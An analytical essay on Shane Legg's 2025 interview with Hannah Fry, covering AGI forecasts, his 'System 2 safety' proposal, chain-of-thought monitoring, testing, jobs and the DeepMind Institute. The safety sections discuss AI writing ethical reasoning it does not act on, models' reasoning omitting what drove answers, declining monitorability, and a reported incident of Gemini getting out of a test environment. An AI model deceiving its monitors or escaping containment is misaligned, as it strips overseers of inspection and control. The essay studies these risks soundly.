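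Legg deserves credit for taking AGI seriously when colleagues were dismissive, but he was not the only one who did. In a comment on the 2009 post, a reader named Tim Tyler pointed out that his own estimate, from October 2008, seemed to match Legg's to the year. People remember Legg's date partly because he later co-founded DeepMind.

There is some evidence that optimists have recently predicted AI progress more accurately than cautious forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little, while AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. That is a reason to take forecasts from inside the labs seriously, but accuracy over 18 months doesn't establish whether Legg's date for AGI is right.

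Legg also predicted in 2009 that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. In September 2026 the person denying it was Legg himself.

### Beyond the human range

Fry asked Legg whether AI would surpass human intelligence, for example by producing scientific theories that people had not managed to find. He thought it would, because the brain is a small, low-power device with slow signals, and a data centre has none of those limits. His figures from Google DeepMind's 2025 episode are below, with the ratios worked out.

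| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10^7 |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 10^6 |
| Signal frequency | About 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 10^8 |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10^7 |

Legg said the advantage was six, seven or maybe eight orders of magnitude on all four measures at once, and his arithmetic is right. He saw no reason for human intelligence to be the upper limit, since machines have already overtaken us in other abilities. His examples were the dragster, which is faster than any sprinter, and the Hubble telescope, which can see farther than any eye.

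The ratios overstate the practical advantage somewhat, because signals in a data centre travel ten million times as fast but also have further to go. Crossing 15 centimetres of brain at 30 metres per second takes five milliseconds, while crossing a 300-metre building at the speed of light takes one microsecond, which is still 5,000 times quicker. Power and frequency are also not independent advantages, since part of the data centre's extra power goes into running at a higher frequency. When a reader of the 2009 post asked how machines could match a brain that runs on 30 watts, Legg replied that a chip's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. Many slow processors can therefore do more than a few fast ones with the same energy, and he thought this helped to explain why the brain needs so little.

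The physical argument shows that the brain, which had to fit inside a skull and run on food, is nowhere near the limit of what matter can do. But the argument covers only hardware, and fast chips can't think without a suitable program. Legg's conclusion also depends on a condition he mentioned to Fry in passing, that "our understanding of how to build intelligent systems develops", and we can't predict from physics whether or how soon that will happen.

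In the 2011 questionnaire, Legg also said that even theoretically optimal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power, and that self-improvement beyond human level "could be very fast, could be impossible". In 2025 he told Fry that computational complexity might keep a superintelligence from being much better than people at certain things.

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a planner has to find the best combination of yes-or-no decisions and has no shortcut, so it must check every combination. Each extra decision doubles the work. A computer ten million times as powerful could handle only about 23 more decisions in the same time, because 2^23 is about 8.4 million. Many real problems have shortcuts, and finding them is part of intelligence. How far a superintelligence could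 get ahead of us, and in which subjects, depends partly on how many problems lack them.

Legg expects superintelligence to come, but he gave Fry no date for it. He said more people should be working on questions including whether it would come "quickly, slowly, never."

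## Making AGI safe and preparing society for it

### System two safety

Legg thinks global competition may make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence. He told Fry in a 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast that, if so, people need to think hard about how to make it "super ethical". He wants an AI to reason explicitly about the ethics of an action before taking it, in a form that people can inspect. He calls this "System 2 safety", after Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. The approach relies on the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer.

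Legg used lying as an example. A simple rule would forbid it because lying is bad, even if dangerous people were looking for someone and a lie would save that person's life. Under Legg's method, the AI would first set out the situation, including who is asking and what they probably intend. It would then list the possible actions, such as telling the truth, refusing to answer or lying, and predict the likely outcome of each. Telling the truth could get the person killed, and refusing to answer might give away the hiding place. Finally, the AI would weigh these outcomes against the norms its developers want it to follow, and in this case protecting a life would outweigh honesty.

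Anyone reading this reasoning could see the cause of a bad decision, which the answer alone wouldn't show. The AI might have had the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a police officer for a murderer, or it might have understood the danger and told the truth anyway, in which case its norms need improving.

Legg argued that such a system should "in principle, actually become more ethical than people", because it could apply its principles more consistently and reason about hard choices at a superhuman level. He also suggested that its ethics might improve as it became more intelligent. An AI that works out consequences should get better at seeing that an action would hurt someone, including new actions that a fixed list of forbidden actions would miss because nobody considered them when writing it.

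But consistency is an advantage only if the principles are good. A perfectly consistent machine would apply a bad principle even where people would often make an exception out of pity.

### Fry's objections

Fry doubted that AI could be really grounded in human ethics when it doesn't experience the world as people do. Legg replied that much of its training data came from people, and that future systems would learn more by acting in the world, eventually in robots. This would give an AI plenty of evidence about what people find painful or unfair, but it wouldn't show that the AI knows what pain is like. That may not matter for many decisions, just as a surgeon can treat a broken leg without having broken one, because patients can describe what hurts.

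Legg pointed out that there is no single human ethics. Norms differ between people, cultures and regions, and he said AI would have to be very good at understanding this. But an AI can understand two sets of norms perfectly and still have to choose between them. If a family asks for help arranging a marriage that the daughter doesn't want, the AI can respect the family's customs or her wishes, but not both. Legg spoke of the ethics "we want it to adhere to" without saying who "we" are.

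Fry raised a harder case, in which a doctor could save five patients by sacrificing a healthy one, and asked how developers could make sure that an AI reasons in the right direction. Legg said that nothing is 100% reliable and then discussed testing and monitoring. His answer addressed error rates, but Fry wanted to know how an AI would tell which principle applies to a case.

His example of the lie suggests a better reply. An AI that reasons can treat the number of lives saved as one consideration among several. It could notice that the healthy patient has not consented and that people would stop going to hospitals that did this. But it will give these points proper weight only if its norms include them, and philosophers still disagree about how much weight they deserve.

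### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even an AI that reasoned perfectly about ethics might not act on its conclusions. A con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to seem trustworthy. An AI could likewise learn which ethical arguments its developers reward and write them out while pursuing some other goal. Its grasp of ethics would then improve with its intelligence, as Legg hopes, but so would its ability to deceive. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. Even if they are right, an AI could write in its chain of thought that an action is wrong without sincerely judging it to be.

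Legg conceded part of this, telling Fry that people have to check whether the written reasoning accurately reflects what the system is "really trying to do". He hoped that tools for looking inside models would help. He cares about intention because he would judge an AI that caused harm while trying to do its best very differently from one that meant to cause harm.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes one such check. Researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer, then looked at whether the models' written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and current ones may score differently, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what produced the answer.

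*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, was published five months before the interview. It called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was another co-author, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

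OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The problem may not be confined to one company. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

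In September 2026, two of Legg's colleagues, Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, wrote *The case for reasoning transparency* for the DeepMind Institute. They argue that the chain of thought lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must strive to preserve this ability.

Legg's plan can't work as he described it if models do their important reasoning where people can't see it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raised the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor. Developers would then have to rely more on inspecting models' internals directly.

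### Testing, monitoring and holding a model back

Besides readable reasoning, Legg pointed to testing and monitoring. Before release, DeepMind tests whether someone can trick a model into helping with dangerous tasks such as developing a bioweapon or hacking. The company chooses precautions based on the abilities it finds, and may withhold the model. After release, it should keep monitoring the system and be ready to withdraw it if failures exceed what the company considers acceptable.

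Legg compared the remaining risk to surgery, which no honest surgeon would call 100% safe. But a surgeon's mistake usually harms one patient, while every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a model handled a billion requests a day and failed seriously on one in a million, there would be 1,000 serious failures a day.

The two tests Legg named are also mainly about people misusing AI, so they might not detect an AI that acted against its developers' wishes without a malicious user prompting it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation. In one, Google's Gemini got out of an outside company's test environment. Withholding a model from release offers little protection in such a case, because the harm happens during testing.

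Better tests for this second danger are hard to design. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

### Extinction and the pace of development

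In 2025, neither Fry nor Legg mentioned human extinction or the possibility that people could lose control of AI. In his 2011 questionnaire, Legg had put the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and called AI the century's top risk. That range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but even 5% would be a substantial risk.

Legg may have become less worried since then, but he didn't tell Fry so, and she didn't ask. He said his main focus now was what happens if AGI arrives and is "reasonably safe". That question is worth studying, but it assumes that developers have already solved the problem he once ranked first. His remark about competition also deserved a follow-up. If companies and countries can't stop even when stopping would be wise, a good safety method may arrive too late.

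Legg was more direct in September 2026. He signed an essay for the launch of the DeepMind Institute that, Constantin reports, raised the possibility of losing control of future self-improving systems. He also told the *Financial Times* that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them. Legg called this "worth considering" but did not commit to it or say what DeepMind would do if its rivals refused to slow down.

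### The appeal to universities

Legg told Fry that he had spoken to the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities. He told them that AGI would arrive within ten years and start doing a significant share of all kinds of cognitive work. He argued that every department studies something in which human intelligence matters, so each should rethink its subject for a world where machine intelligence is cheap and abundant. A law faculty, for example, might ask how many trainees firms will need and who is liable for an AI's advice. He thought nowhere near enough people were doing this.

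Fry asked if it felt like March 2020, when experts were warning of a pandemic and everyone else was still in the pub. Legg said it did, a bit. He partly defended the people in the pub, because most predictions of enormous change come to nothing and ignoring them is usually sensible. He thinks the exceptions are changes driven by fundamentals that people can understand in advance.

Legg's comparison with the early pandemic is better as a description of how he feels than as an argument. In March 2020 epidemiologists could count infections and estimate how quickly they were doubling, but AI has no single equivalent count. Legg also went on to say that he did not expect the largest disruptions within the next few years.

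Fry's comparison put experts ahead of the public, but Legg said that many ordinary people are in some ways ahead of experts in fields such as law or economics. He said these experts like to think their own subject is too deep for AI, and often judge AI by a model they tried a year ago. People outside technology, by contrast, ask him whether AI doesn't already have human intelligence, since it speaks more languages than they do and can explain their tax returns.

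That second group is wrong about the present by Legg's definition, because he told Fry that AI had not yet reached even minimal AGI. They may still be better prepared for what comes next, but Legg's evidence comes from conversations with people he happened to meet. Testing this properly would mean asking specialists and the public the same questions about what AI will be able to do by a given date, then scoring their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, so some well-informed people expect it much later than Legg does. That doesn't show that they are mistaken, or that the public would make better forecasts.

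### Jobs and income

Legg predicted that over the next few years AI would go from being a useful tool to doing a meaningful share of valuable work, at different speeds in different fields. In software, a job that once needed 100 engineers might need 20 who use advanced AI.

This doesn't mean that 80% of software engineers will lose their jobs. If each engineer produces five times as much and the price of software falls to a fifth, customers will probably buy more of it. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, ε. When ε is constant, a fivefold fall in price multiplies the amount bought by 5^ε, so the number of engineers needed is

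100 × 5^(ε − 1).

If demand does not increase (ε = 0), 20 of the 100 engineers keep their jobs, which is Legg's figure. About 45 keep them if ε is 0.5, and all 100 do if ε is 1. Above that, employment grows. The calculation assumes that 20 engineers can do the work that 100 did before and that customers get the whole saving.

Employment figures for 2026 can't settle the question, since Legg's prediction covers several years and hiring also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, wrote that the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged" despite rapid progress in AI agents, and he expects the effects to appear in wages before employment. His remark is about the whole economy, not software engineers in particular. A good test of Legg's prediction would track software engineers' pay as well as their numbers, and would look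 separately at new graduates, who Fry said were noticing the effects first.

Legg's rule of thumb for other occupations is that if a person can do a job entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop, advanced AI will be able to do at least some of it. That includes a lot of very well-paid work, such as negotiating international mergers. Plumbers are safer for now, because robots would have to become both good enough and cheap enough to replace them. Some laptop work may also survive if customers value the person behind it, as in Legg's example of an influencer.

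When Fry asked if this would lead to massive inequality, Legg said that people might no longer be able to rely on exchanging their labour for a share of what the economy produces. He expected there to be much more to share, but a larger economy can still leave workers poorer. If output doubled from 100 to 200 while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would drop from 60 to 40. Legg said society would need another way to distribute wealth, but he didn't propose one to Fry.

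### Would an AGI be conscious?

Legg doesn't think current systems are conscious, and he said that nobody really knows whether future ones will be. DeepMind has a group studying the question. He has asked leading experts whether a future Gemini model would be conscious if it were in a humanoid robot, learned, combined its senses, remembered its own history and talked about its consciousness. Some said it probably would and others said it probably wouldn't, but they admitted that they were not absolutely sure.

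Asking the robot wouldn't settle whether it is conscious. Legg noted that people can already get a model to talk about its consciousness with the right prompt, and these models have learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe their own. He also saw no agreed way to turn the question into something scientists can measure. But he felt sure that people will disagree about whether AIs are conscious, and that society will have to cope with the disagreement.

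### The DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind began acting on Legg's appeal within weeks of the interview, advertising for a chief AGI economist in January 2026, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). On 16 September it launched the DeepMind Institute under Legg, Manyika and Hassabis. The institute aims to make academic research accessible to the public and to publish a range of views, according to Curi's *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026).

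The institute's essay *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) addresses the question Legg left open with Fry. Jacobs and Imas evaluate eleven policies by how well each would protect people's welfare and agency, how feasible it is, and whether it would still work if AI developed differently than they expect.

A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures and recommends starting from a negative income tax, in which the government tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the money as earnings rise. With a threshold of £20,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earned nothing would receive £10,000, and someone who earned £10,000 would receive £5,000. This would help an engineer who had lost a job or taken a worse one. But if machines did nearly all the work, almost everyone would qualify for the full payment and there would be few wages left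 to tax, so the money would have to come from somewhere else, such as company profits.

Legg has since co-written a paper on the economic transition. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that large economic changes depend on how well AI agents work together as well as on their individual skills. A company normally stops growing when coordinating more people costs more than buying the work from outside. AI agents that cooperate very well could remove that limit and allow much larger firms. According to Imas, the paper defines thresholds such as minimal AGI by how they transform the economy, which is close to the approach Legg contrasted with his own when he spoke to Fry.

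There is an obvious conflict of interest in an AI developer leading this debate, although no published criticism of its role has turned up. The institute says that its essays are not Google's official view, and it publishes outsiders such as Cave (2026), a Cambridge academic who wrote *Principles for a New Utopianism*. But the other four essays on its early homepage were written entirely by Google or Google DeepMind employees. Google also stands to profit from AGI, so it has a direct financial interest in how governments tax those profits.
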